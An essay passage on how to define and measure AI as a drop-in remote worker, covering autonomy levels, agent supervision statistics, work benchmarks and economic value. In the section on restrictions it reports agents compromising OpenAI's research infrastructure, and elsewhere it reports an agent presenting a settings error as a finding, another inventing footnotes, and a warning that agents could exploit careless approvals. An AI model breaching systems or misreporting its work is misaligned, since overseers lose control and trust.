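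The result depends on the success rate chosen as the threshold. Suppose an AI closes the books correctly 85% of the time alone and 97% of the time when the owner approves unusual entries. It is at level 5 with a threshold of 80% and at level 4 with a threshold of 95%. "Highly autonomous" therefore means little without a stated success rate. The procedure also measures how much help an agent needs, which can differ from how much its developers designed it to request. For example, an agent that asks permission for everything might do just as well without receiving any replies.

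### Onboarding and learning on the job

The simplest way for a company to give an AI its private knowledge is to put documents into the model's context, the text it can take into account at one time. By 2025 several models could accept a million tokens, or about four weeks of human thinking at Aschenbrenner's rate of 240,000 tokens a week. The AI bookkeeper could read the supplier contracts, last year's ledger and the owner's old emails before it started. But a model can overlook an important sentence in a long text, and the context disappears when the session ends unless some software saves it.

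Stored notes last longer. After the January close, the AI might write in a file that the landlord's invoice includes a deposit, then read the file in February. Notes take little effort to keep, and a person can inspect them. They help only if the AI records the right things and reads the notes at the right time. A wrong note can also lead the AI to repeat a mistake every month.

The most thorough method is to train the model further on the company's work, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. This could teach it habits that are hard to put into words, but it costs more, can damage skills the model already had, and makes it harder to find out what the model has learned. A developer serving thousands of companies would have to keep their private information apart, probably with a separate set of weight changes for each one.

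The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025) that AI hasn't replaced office workers mainly because it learns poorly on the job. He had spent more than 100 hours building AI tools for his podcast, including some to tidy transcripts and choose clips. He rated them about five out of ten and couldn't coach them to improve as he would an employee. He argued that people are valuable more because they build up context, study their failures and find small improvements as they practice than because of their raw intelligence.

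Patel thought written notes would be a poor substitute for learning on the job. He compared them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next student only written instructions to play from. He also described how Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, would undo an improvement they had worked out together because the summary of their session left out the reason for it. He estimated that if AI progress had stopped in mid-2025, the models of the time would have eliminated less than a quarter of white-collar jobs.

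An AI that forgets what it learns takes more time to supervise, even if its first month is as good as a person's. Suppose a human bookkeeper asks 20 questions in the first month, then half as many each month as the month before. That comes to about 40 questions in a year, which take the owner a little over 3 hours to answer at five minutes each. An AI that starts afresh each month would ask 240, which would take 20 hours. Good notes could remove most of that difference, because many of the answers would be simple facts. Notes would help less with judgment, such as sensing which customers are about to stop paying.

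There has been some progress since Patel wrote. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said in January 2026 that the company was exploring whether models can "continue to learn out in the wild" after training, according to Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026). In August the newsletter The Sequence described PAST-Bench, a Princeton University test of whether personal agents turn stored experience into better work later. Its developers used the results to redesign an agent, which increased the agent's average gain from experience. So the design of an agent's memory affects how much it learns, but the redesigned agent may still not learn as well as a person.

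In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel expects faster progress than he did before, with AI matching the best experts in every field by 2030. One of his reasons is how quickly AI advanced in mathematics, but mathematics requires unusually little onboarding. The problem statement and the published literature contain nearly everything a solver needs, while much of what a bookkeeper needs to know is in the owner's head.

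How much learning on the job matters depends on whom the AI replaces. A contractor hired for three months learns a good deal, but much of it would fit in a handover file, and companies already cope when contractors leave. For that job, long context and good notes may be enough. An AI that replaces somebody with ten years of experience has to learn much more, and written records alone may not be enough.

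### Supervision of agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the most detailed public data on how closely people supervise agents. It covers Claude Code and nearly a million sampled actions by agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models. The median Claude Code turn, the stretch of work it does before stopping, lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile was over 45 minutes in early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes about three months earlier. A turn ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted, so a short turn may simply mean a small task.

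As people gain experience with Claude Code, they approve fewer of its actions individually but interrupt it more often. New users let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching for trouble, much as a manager does once an employee has settled in.

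Among Anthropic's staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The models may have improved, but the staff were also learning how to use them. Across the wider sample, a person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of agents' actions. Anthropic relied on Claude to make that judgment and couldn't see any checks that customers made later. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, so the sample provides little evidence about jobs such as bookkeeping.

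People most often interrupted Claude Code to supply missing technical context or make a correction (32% of interruptions). This fits Patel's argument, although the category mixes things the agent couldn't have known with things it got wrong. In another 5%, the user had changed the requirements, which no worker could fairly be blamed for. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model can partly detect its own uncertainty, but cautions that it may ask needless questions or stop at the wrong times.

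OpenAI's researchers delegated 3.1 agent-workdays of work for every human workday. Even if they had done nothing but supervise, an eight-hour agent-day could have received only about 2 hours and 35 minutes of human attention on average. The actual figure must have been much lower, since the researchers also had their own work to do. The agents also took over some of the help that people used to give each other. Several teams that had held office hours for troubleshooting experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them.

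How independently the agents work depends heavily on the kind of task. Their unaided success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks was 46% in October, but results varied widely. Udinmwen (2026), in a TechRadar article, reports 79% success at checking training runs and 75% failure on complex code for inference (running a trained model). A lab could give an agent most of the first job but would still need an engineer for the second. Someone who does both would keep the job, but the work would change.

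Google DeepMind's figure shows more human involvement. In October 2026, about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The safety report for Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found that AI had automated some parts of AI research, but people remained involved and the whole process had not sped up significantly. People may also review the changes that AI makes alone. When AI was writing 75% of Google's new code, human developers reviewed it afterwards, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*.

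These percentages can't be used to rank the companies, because each company counts something different. An agent that needs help at 1% of its steps will need it at least once in about half of all 70-step tasks. Two companies using the same agent could therefore truthfully report that people help with 1% or 50% of the work, depending on whether they count steps or tasks. For the bookkeeper's employer, the more useful figure would be how many hours of human time each month's accounts take.

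### Inability and lack of permission

An AI may need a person because it can't do something or because it isn't allowed to. Claude Code stops for both reasons. In 12% of cases it lacked a password or other access, in 11% it stopped to get approval before acting, and in 35% it offered the user a choice between approaches. It may have offered the choice because it was uncertain or because the decision belonged to the user. Claude Code's default settings also require a person to approve each action, so new users may supervise it more because of the settings than because they doubt the model.

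Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Its evidence is that the longest turns lengthened steadily, without jumps when new models came out, which suggests that users' trust and habits were limiting how long agents worked. It also cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take humans nearly five hours, though it warns that the figures aren't directly comparable. The case is weaker than it looks because METR's estimate is for a 50% success rate, and an owner who refuses to let an AI work alone at that rate is responding sensibly to its limits.

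Some restrictions would remain even if the AI never made a mistake. A bank may insist on a human signature, or the law may reserve a task for a licensed person. Liability is another reason to keep a person involved. If a human contractor wrongly releases a donor's money, the owner can sue her or claim on her insurance. An AI has no money and can't be sued, so the owner must bear the loss or try to recover it from a company that sold or built the system. Feng and colleagues recommend their lowest level of autonomy for high-stakes expert work partly because leaving people out can cause legal trouble.

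Company policy can also limit an AI's autonomy. The TrustX framework adopts Feng and colleagues' autonomy levels and requires stricter controls at higher ones, so a business that follows it might keep an AI at level 3 to avoid the extra paperwork at level 4. Feng and colleagues propose that outside bodies certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. A certificate would lapse if the agent's model or tools changed, which would be a problem for an AI that learns on the job by updating its weights, because its model would keep changing after certification.

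A restriction can also be a response to what the AI has done. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training and restored it with significant new restrictions. The agents were as capable as before, but they had shown that they couldn't be trusted with so much access. An employee who broke into the company's servers would also lose her access, and most people would see her behavior as part of the problem.

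One way to separate the causes is to give the AI full access in a realistic copy of the company, where mistakes do no harm, and see how much help it still needs. Any help it no longer needs was due to limited permissions. Another way is to compare its access with a human's. Many companies don't let the person who records payments also approve them, to make fraud harder. If an AI bookkeeper needs a second person to approve a payment, it is as independent as the human it replaced.

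### Whether AI should resemble an employee

Some researchers think an employee is the wrong model for AI because it encourages developers to build systems that act on their own more than is useful or safe. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues that risks increase as people hand over more control. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that an agent can gain autonomy only if people direct or oversee it less. A less independent AI can also be very useful. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that AGI could be an "oracle" that gives excellent answers and predictions without pursuing goals in the world. A small company might get much of what it wants from an AI that reads the ledger, flags suspicious entries and explains them but can't change anything, though that AI would hardly count as progress under the drop-in definition.

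Employers want to save people's time however AGI is defined. An owner who pays an accountant $80 an hour to check every page has a reason to want less checking. *From AGI to ASI* describes economic and practical pressure to reduce human oversight as a significant driver of autonomy. Definitions still have some influence, because companies choose research goals and advertise progress toward them. OpenAI's automated researcher is one such goal, but OpenAI specifies that it should work under human supervision.

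The objection also tends to overlook the limits built into the employee model. Employees have managers, restricted access and colleagues who approve their payments. Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and act on it, and which depends partly on the tools an agent has. A drop-in bookkeeper needs many tools but can still ask before using the dangerous ones. Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, and the human-contractor standard doesn't require level 5. The objection is therefore much stronger against a definition that allows no help than against one that allows normal supervision.

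Normal supervision is a safeguard only if people are attentive. Feng and colleagues warn that users may approve actions without thinking, and that an agent with bad goals could exploit this to gain more freedom. The experienced programmers in Anthropic's data seem to have avoided the problem so far, since they interrupted more often as they approved fewer actions. But they can usually tell when code is going wrong. A shop owner who doesn't understand accounts, and hired a bookkeeper for that reason, would find it much harder to know when to step in.

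## How AI performs on tests of real remote work

Several organizations test AI on work that people do for pay, and their results differ widely. In February 2026, the best AI did at least as well as a professional on 74% of the tasks in one test and on 4% of the projects in another.

### The Remote Labor Index

The low score came from the Remote Labor Index. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it from projects that freelancers had already completed for clients on Upwork, an online marketplace. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the index contains 240 projects in 23 fields, representing more than 6,000 hours of work worth over $140,000. One client wanted a 3D model of some earbuds and five animations of their features. Another wanted "Singing in the Rain" arranged for a particular set of instruments.

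The average project took the freelancer 29 hours and cost the client about $600, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review of three tests of this kind. The freelancers reported their own hours, but these were fairly consistent with their pay. Each freelancer had worked at least 2,000 hours on Upwork.

The AI receives the client's brief and files and has to produce the finished work. Human evaluators then compare it with what the freelancer delivered, judging as a reasonable client would. The main result is the automation rate, the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's, with no partial credit.

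The test includes only projects whose results people can judge by looking or listening, so it has a lot of design, video, audio and architecture work. A month-end close would fit badly because accounts can look correct and still contain errors.

The best automation rate was 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 had raised it to 4.17% by February 2026, and in July the Center for AI Safety reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Newer models haven't always done better. Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.25%, lower than several older systems.

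The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gave Fable 5's initial score as 16.1%, and explained that the testers had evaluated only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. That score equals 35 successes, so the rate would have been 14.6% if Fable 5 had failed the other 22 projects. The later score of 15.8% matches 38 successes out of 240, so the testers may have since run the missing projects and found that the model succeeded at three.

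With so few projects, 38 successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 21%. The improvement since 2025, when the best agent succeeded at six projects, is far too large to be luck. But the five-project gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in July could easily be luck.

The test conditions improved along with the models. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. By July 2026, each agent had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor when the project called for one, and a computer with more than 30 professional programs. The testers also added an AI critic that sent weak work back. Part of the sixfold increase must come from better tools and more time. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 can be compared more directly because both worked under the new conditions, and Fable 5 did almost twice as well. Fable 5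 had a larger budget, $150 per project against $50, but mainly because it costs more to run.

Those budgets are well below a freelancer's fee, but most of the work was unusable. If Fable 5 had spent its full budget every time, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, more than the average client paid a freelancer. The real figure was lower, because the testers set the budget high enough that few projects would use it up. A client would also have had to review about six deliverables to find an acceptable one.

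The Center for AI Safety published three examples of Fable 5's work and judged none of them acceptable as a finished product. In one, the client wanted an engagement ring redrawn with a marquise-cut stone instead of an emerald-cut one, plus realistic pictures in two colors of gold. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier models' attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were rounded and crude. Another client wanted a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The newer models' animations were smoother and better synchronized with the voiceover, but still not as good as the professional's.

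These scores predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. In July the Center for AI Safety considered operating professional software one of agents' weakest skills, and agents have since improved at it. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. The newer models would probably beat 15.8% on the index, but OSWorld tasks are too different from freelance projects to show by how much.

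### Why longer projects were not harder

METR's time horizons rest on the idea that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety checked whether this holds for freelance work by grouping the projects by how long they had taken the professional. Each model's success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as the hours went up, so the center decided not to calculate a time horizon.

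At Ord's constant failure rate, an AI that finished half of all 10-hour projects would finish fewer than 2% of 60-hour ones. The flat result suggests that agents fail at freelance projects mostly because they can't do some part of the work, rather than because errors pile up.

The number of hours a project takes a person also depends on how much fine detail it has, which matters less to a computer. Brand and Burnham looked at the ten public projects and concluded that the long ones involve a lot of fiddly detail, which takes a person time to get right. The earbuds project took 60 hours. A program can place a thousand small objects as easily as ten, once it has their positions. The Center for AI Safety notes that current models can finish in minutes some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours. Yet they still can't transcribe music or try out a game in real time, which a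 skilled person can do quickly.

Even Fable 5 had only 38 successes, and the weaker models had 20 or fewer, so each group of projects contained only a handful of successes, too few to rule out a moderate decline. Each long project was also still a single project, so producing a 60-hour animation doesn't show that an AI can work for the same client for a year.

If the finding holds up, the task lengths in definitions such as Amodei's are a poor measure of how much of a remote worker's job an AI can do. A design studio would learn more from a list of the kinds of work the AI can and can't do.

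### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's jobs. In February 2026 Anson Ho, a senior researcher there, tried to hand over three of his regular tasks to the models. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes the results, none of which he would have used.

Claude Code had to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than 40 adjustable settings. The site worked, but many of its predictions differed greatly from the real model's. ChatGPT Atlas, an AI web browser, had to move a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter service Substack. It copied the main text but made up the footnotes.

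The remaining task was to write an article from survey data Ho supplied. Claude Opus 4.5's first draft left out graphs and some of the survey questions, and explained the results with unsupported claims. Ho gave it two rounds of feedback, about 40 comments in all. The next versions fixed some problems and introduced others, and he decided it would be easier to start from scratch. Most managers would worry about an employee who needed that much correction and still didn't produce a usable article. But Ho had picked tasks he expected to be difficult, and spent only 30 to 60 minutes on each experiment.

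He forecast a 50% chance that AI could do the website task by late 2027, the publishing task by mid-2028, and the article task, with two rounds of comments allowed, by late 2028 or early 2029.

Epoch expanded the experiment into a regular test called the Epoch Automation Reports. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October set-up in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new hire would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

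In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest. Both averaged 65%, meaning that the models' work met 65% of the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee's. Hong and colleagues count that as failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back every output if a person had submitted it. They reserve 100% for work that is good enough to automate.

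A score of 65% doesn't mean that AI could take over 65% of the work, because the models may have met the easy criteria and missed those that take up most of a person's time. For instance, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that somebody could run.

One of GPT-6 Astra's failures shows how a small mistake can make a whole report wrong, however well it is written. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, Astra set the output length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models can do. A careful researcher would have checked the settings first.

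Fable 5.1's typical failure was poor taste. Given many examples of Epoch's graphics, it crammed so much information into its own that readers would have struggled to find the point, while Epoch's designer made a clean, simple chart. The leading models generally did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and worse when they had to pick up a pattern from examples or judge what mattered. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trouble even with the well-defined tasks.

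By the human-contractor standard, Epoch's October test was too strict in one respect, because the models couldn't ask questions or revise their work after comments. People at Epoch do both. Ho writes that he usually gets many helpful comments on his own drafts, so a human first draft might not meet every criterion either. Ho's February experiment suggests that feedback might not have been enough, but it used a much older model, and by autumn a couple of comments might have fixed some of the work. A version of the test with the feedback a new employee gets would settle whether feedback is enough.

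Epoch had already removed one task because AI had become good enough at it. Hong and colleagues report that Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable basic chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. That success rate is enough here because anyone who knows the data can see in a few seconds whether a simple chart is right, and ask for another if it isn't.

In November, Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models. Hong found that neither Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra met the employee standard, although they had the two highest scores on Epoch's index of general AI ability and were working for an employer that knows AI well. These results come from one small organization with unusual work, and the models might do much better at a company whose staff mostly fill in standard forms.

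### GDPval and APEX-Agents

The 74% score came from GDPval, a test that OpenAI designed to cover a wide range of the economy. OpenAI started with the nine industries that contribute most to US gross domestic product (GDP) and chose 44 occupations from them that involve a lot of digital work. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in all. The average task takes a professional about seven hours. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker prepares a price quote that follows World Health Organization standards. In another, a government employee answers a question about a retirement savings plan.

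Experts compare the AI's work with a human professional's and either pick the one they prefer or call it a tie. Brand and Burnham add the wins and ties, because on some tasks nobody could do much better than the human did. When OpenAI launched the test in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 led with 47%, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*, a newsletter on the economics of AI. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties).

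The experts preferred the person's work on the remaining 26% of tasks. The score doesn't show how much worse the AI's work was on those tasks. An expert might have preferred the human's price quote because it was laid out better, or because the AI had left a zero off the price.

Mercor, the company behind the accounting test, also made APEX-Agents, which covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Professionals in those fields wrote 480 tasks, which take an expert about two hours on average. An AI might have to work out whether a data breach exposed personal data under European privacy law, or which employees of a food manufacturer are most ready for a training program. It has to find the relevant documents in a file system that also holds duplicates, half-finished work and files from unrelated projects. Another AI then checks the answer against a list of facts it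 should contain.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score in February 2026, at 30%. The test may understate what models could do. Its makers revised the tasks to be harder for AI, so the tasks may not represent ordinary work in these professions. The agents also had to manage 79 tools, many of which only repackage common programming libraries that models can already use. Brand and Burnham suspect that an ordinary coding agent such as Claude Code would have done better.

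The table compares the four tests. The scores count different things and come from different months.

| Test | Work | Average human time | What the score counts | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 240 past freelance projects, mostly multimedia | 29 hours | Projects on which people judge the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's | 15.8% (July 2026) |
| Epoch Automation Reports | 11 tasks from one research organization | Not stated | Criteria for employees' work that the AI meets | 65% (October 2026) |
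| GDPval | 1,320 tasks written for the test, in 44 occupations | 7 hours | Tasks on which experts prefer the AI's work or call it a tie | 74% (February 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | 480 tasks written for the test, in three professions | 2 hours | Tasks on which an AI judge finds the required facts | 30% (February 2026) |

### Why GDPval scores are so much higher

GPT-5.2 won or tied 71% of comparisons on GDPval but matched the freelancer on 2.5% of Remote Labor Index projects, so differences between models don't explain the gap between the two tests. The judging method doesn't explain much of it either, since in both tests people compare the AI's work with a professional's and count a tie as a success.

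Most of the difference probably comes from what the AI has to produce. GDPval mainly consists of research and writing tasks, delivered as documents and spreadsheets, which language models have had years of training to make. The Remote Labor Index requires 3D models, animations and music. Brand and Burnham describe work with images, sound and video as a weakness of the whole field. The agents also had to use free alternatives to some standard tools, because Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't run on the Linux computers that the testers used.

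Brand and Burnham also thought the Remote Labor Index was harder because its projects were longer, averaging 29 hours against GDPval's seven. That seemed reasonable in February, but the July results make it less convincing, because models did not do clearly better on the index's shorter projects, as they should have if length were a major cause.

The sources disagree about how complete the instructions are. Windfall Trust argues that GDPval's prompts are highly detailed while real clients leave a lot out, so AI does well only when someone has fully explained the job. But Brand and Burnham report that reviewers checked the freelance briefs for complete instructions and materials. Both may be partly right, since a brief can give every measurement of an apartment and still leave the designer to decide what would look good, whereas a request for a price quote leaves fewer such choices.

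The human work that the AI has to match may also differ between the tests. The freelancers did their work for paying clients, long before anyone asked to use it in a test, while GDPval's experts did theirs for the test itself. Brand and Burnham could not find out how the experts were paid. If some of them put in less effort than they would for a customer, their work was easier for the AI to match. About 5% of GDPval tasks also assume a date that has now passed, such as one that asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025. A model with web access has an advantage on these tasks because it can look up what happened.

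A high GDPval score is therefore good evidence that AI can write many kinds of office documents about as well as professionals, but it is weak evidence of how well AI can do remote work that involves drawing, animating or composing. The Remote Labor Index has the opposite bias. Its scores of 2.5% or even 15.8% would be too pessimistic a guide to how an AI would handle a single set of accounts, because bookkeeping is much more like GDPval's tasks.

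People also disagree about which work a test should include. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) call it a mistake to choose fields by their share of GDP. They argue that many tasks aren't valuable enough to justify paying for a model like Fable 5.2, so a test of the best models should concentrate on fields where those models will matter most. Their own test, GDPx, has 206 tasks in areas such as chip design, law and biology, and leaves out government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra led it in November 2026, despite poor results in software engineering. Choosing fields this way makes sense for comparing expensive models, but it doesn't suit a definition of AGI that covers all remote jobs, since an AI that couldn't do a property manager's paperwork wouldn't meet that definition.

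### Whether a perfect score would mean that a job is automated

Brand and Burnham argue that even a perfect score on the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and APEX-Agents would not show that AI had automated a profession. In all three, the AI gets one fixed set of instructions and submits one set of results. Each task is also isolated from the rest of a business, including its policies, strategy and other ongoing work. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index provide only the files that the task needs, so the AI doesn't have to identify the relevant ones.

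Much of a job is getting to the point where a test like this begins. A GDPval task based on the monthly close might include the ledger, the bank statement, the unpaid bills and an instruction to reconcile them. Before the task could be written, a person would have noticed that a statement was missing, asked the bank for it, and found out from the owner how to treat an odd deposit. An AI that did the written task perfectly every time would save the bookkeeper hours of work, but she would spend more of her day preparing tasks and checking results. Brand and Burnham compare this to what coding agents have done to programming, and expect progress on these tests to make models useful "more as assistants for performing isolated tasks than drop-in replacements for entire jobs".

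Jobs also change as AI takes over parts of them. Ho gives the example of Epoch's podcast, which staff used to prepare for mostly by writing questions. If AI gets better at writing them, the hard part becomes understanding the guest's answers and thinking of a good follow-up on the spot. Anyone who had defined the job as writing questions would then declare it automated too early. Ho expects AI to overcome the last of these obstacles eventually, but thinks the process can go on for a surprisingly long time.

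The argument applies less to freelancers than to employees. As Brand and Burnham acknowledge, freelance projects naturally come with little background, so the Remote Labor Index resembles real work more closely than GDPval does. A client who wants one ring drawn doesn't care whether the designer understands the client's business strategy. If an AI matched professionals on nearly every project in the index, many such clients would have no reason to hire a person, except perhaps to help them work out what to ask for.

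Epoch AI also pointed out that models had caught up with the experts on GDPval by February 2026, while AI's effects on the economy remained muted. This is weak evidence, because companies take time to adopt new tools, so even a perfectly realistic test could run ahead of the economy. The Automation Reports are better evidence. They gave newer models the background that a new employee gets, and the models still produced nothing that Epoch would have accepted from its staff. But the tasks differed from GDPval's, so the result can't show how much of the difficulty came from the messier setting.

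### What an employer would still not know

None of these scores shows whether an AI would succeed at the same task again. The Remote Labor Index counts how many different projects an AI completes. Fable 5 might complete the same 38 projects every time and never the others, or it might have roughly a one-in-six chance of completing each project in the index. Only repeated attempts, like the eight per task in the accounting test, would distinguish between these possibilities.

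The tests also don't measure whether an AI can keep doing a job over time. The projects in the Remote Labor Index add up to about three years of full-time work, but they are 240 separate assignments, and an agent doesn't need to remember anything from one to the next. An AI with no memory of its earlier work could do well on all four tests, and an employer would discover the problem only after a few months.

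Clients often change their minds when they see a first version. A couple who wanted a marquise-cut stone may decide that the ring looks too heavy, and a good designer will make the band thinner without changing the rest. The tests contain no such requests. This can make AI look better than it would be at work, since Opus 4.5 created new problems when it acted on Ho's comments. It can also make AI look worse, because some of the freelancers may have improved their work after talking to the client, and the AI has to match that final version without that conversation.

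The AI works alone in these tests, so it doesn't have to chase a supplier for an invoice, take over from a colleague who is ill, or tell a manager that a deadline is impossible. The models in Epoch's test had Google accounts but had to finish without help. The test therefore couldn't reward a model for asking a good question, and may have encouraged it to guess.

A harmless failure also lowers the score as much as a disastrous one. Suppose two AI bookkeepers both produce unacceptable accounts one month in four. One leaves out page numbers and mislabels a column, while the other pays the same supplier twice and releases a donor's restricted money. They would have the same automation rate, but any sensible owner would prefer the first. In a test, somebody marks the work as a failure and nothing else happens. Ho came closer to a real consequence when his AI agent was moving the article to Substack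 and its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article, with its invented footnotes, to more than ten thousand subscribers.

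## What replacing all remote work would be worth

No AI has yet replaced a remote employee in tests like these. Aschenbrenner expected economic value to jump when the drop-in remote worker arrives, rather than rise in step with the models' abilities.

### The "sonic boom" argument

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner suggested that companies might jump quickly from getting modest value out of AI to automating many of their remote jobs, which he called a "sonic boom". Weaker models need a lot of "schlep", his word for tedious adaptation, and a drop-in worker would need far less. He thought developers might finish the drop-in worker before companies had finished adapting to the weaker models.

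For example, a company might spend a year connecting a weak AI to its bank account and invoices and writing rules for unusual payments. If a drop-in AI bookkeeper went on sale before the project was finished, the company could abandon the project and start using the new AI within days.

Aschenbrenner was right that weaker models need a lot of adaptation. When OpenAI (2026) introduced Frontier, its platform for "AI coworkers", it wrote that companies are held back by "how agents are built and run in their organizations", not by the models' intelligence. OpenAI brought in four consulting firms, including McKinsey and Accenture, to redesign customers' workflows and connect their systems (*Introducing Frontier Alliances*, 2026). In May, OpenAI (2026) launched a separate Deployment Company with more than $4 billion and about 150 engineers and specialists to work inside customers' organizations.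 By July, another acquisition was set to bring the number of engineers into the hundreds, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026). Amazon's cloud business announced a $1 billion organization to place thousands of engineers with customers, according to TechRadar's *Who really needs Forward Deployed Engineers around AI?*.

OpenAI sells this help, so it has a reason to blame its customers' organizations rather than its models. An experienced accountant who moves to a new country can be useful within weeks, without her employer needing consultants to prepare for her. If an AI needs a team of engineers before it can start, it probably lacks some of the abilities that let her start so easily. That would fit Aschenbrenner's argument, since he expected the work of adapting to shrink once models gained those abilities.

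### Whether an AI employee would need little integration

OpenAI says its AI coworkers need onboarding, institutional knowledge, feedback, access to the right systems, and clear permissions, all of which companies already provide to people. It also says many agent products fail because the data they need is scattered and each connection to a company's systems becomes a separate project. A drop-in worker could solve part of this by looking for a missing file or asking a colleague where it is. But it couldn't give itself permission to see the payroll, and the company would still have to decide who is responsible if the worker pays the wrong supplier.

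Replacing people one for one is also the least valuable way to use such an AI. A company that replaced its bookkeeper would get the same accounts for less money. To get much more value, it would have to use far more remote work than it could previously afford. A small company needs only one set of accounts a month, so a hundred AI bookkeepers would be no better than one. It might ask the AI to forecast its cash every day or negotiate with every supplier, but then somebody would have to act on the forecasts, and the suppliers would have to deal with the extra negotiation. So even with a perfect AI employee, companies would have to reorganize a lot before they got most of the benefit.

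Some of the work companies do for weaker models will also make a drop-in worker easier and faster to adopt. Once a company has tidied its records and decided what an AI may see, it doesn't have to do so again for a better AI. The earlier spending is therefore not wasted, as most of it would be if the new AI needed no preparation.

### What weaker models already earn

A jump would be most visible if AI earned little beforehand. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) combines the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, extrapolating recent sales to a full year. The total tripled in 2024, grew more than fourfold in 2025, and then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion by August 2026. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) puts OpenAI's figure at $50 billion in October. Anthropic reported about $81 billion for the end of that month (EconoTimes,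 2026, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*), bringing the total to about $131 billion.

If Aschenbrenner expected companies to get little from AI that still needs adaptation and checking, he underestimated how much they would pay for it. But $131 billion in revenue is less than 1% of even 2019 US output, so there is room for revenue to grow much more. Revenue can also understate or overstate AI's value, because customers may gain more than they pay or spend money on projects that fail.

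Combined revenue is already growing so fast that a sonic boom might be hard to recognize. If it grew fourfold a year for two more years, it would pass $2 trillion without any break in the trend. A drop-in worker might arrive during that time and cause much of the increase, but the revenue figures alone wouldn't show it.

### How much work is remote

The size of any jump depends on how much of the economy's work an AI could do through a computer. In a 2025 analysis for Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett used GPT-4o to classify the tasks in O*NET, a US government database of occupations. The model labeled 34% of the tasks as ones people could do remotely. Barnett checked a small random selection by hand and found the labels reasonable.

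An earlier study by Dingel and Neiman found that 37% of US jobs, which pay about 46% of wages, can be done entirely from home. They ruled out jobs based on survey answers, such as whether workers rarely use email, spend every day outdoors or often deal with violent people. Barnett's similar percentage measures something different. In Barnett's data, the five most important tasks were all remote in only about 13% of occupations, and the top three in 18%. Barnett suggests that these shares may be lower than Dingel and Neiman's because they asked which jobs people could do from home in a pandemic, when customers and employers accepted substitutes they wouldn't normally want.

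For a drop-in worker, the 13% may be closer to the right measure than the 34%, because an AI that takes over a job must be able to do all of the job's important tasks. But the 13% is a share of occupations, not of workers or wages, so it can't be used directly as a share of the economy. A company could also reorganize its jobs so that one shop manager does the physical tasks of three managers and an AI does all their paperwork. That would bring the share closer to 34%, but it would require the adaptation that a drop-in worker was supposed to avoid.

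### Barnett's model

Barnett then asked how much total output would grow if AI could supply remote work in very large quantities. The answer depends mainly on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily one kind of work can replace another in production. When σ is below 1, the scarcer kind limits output.

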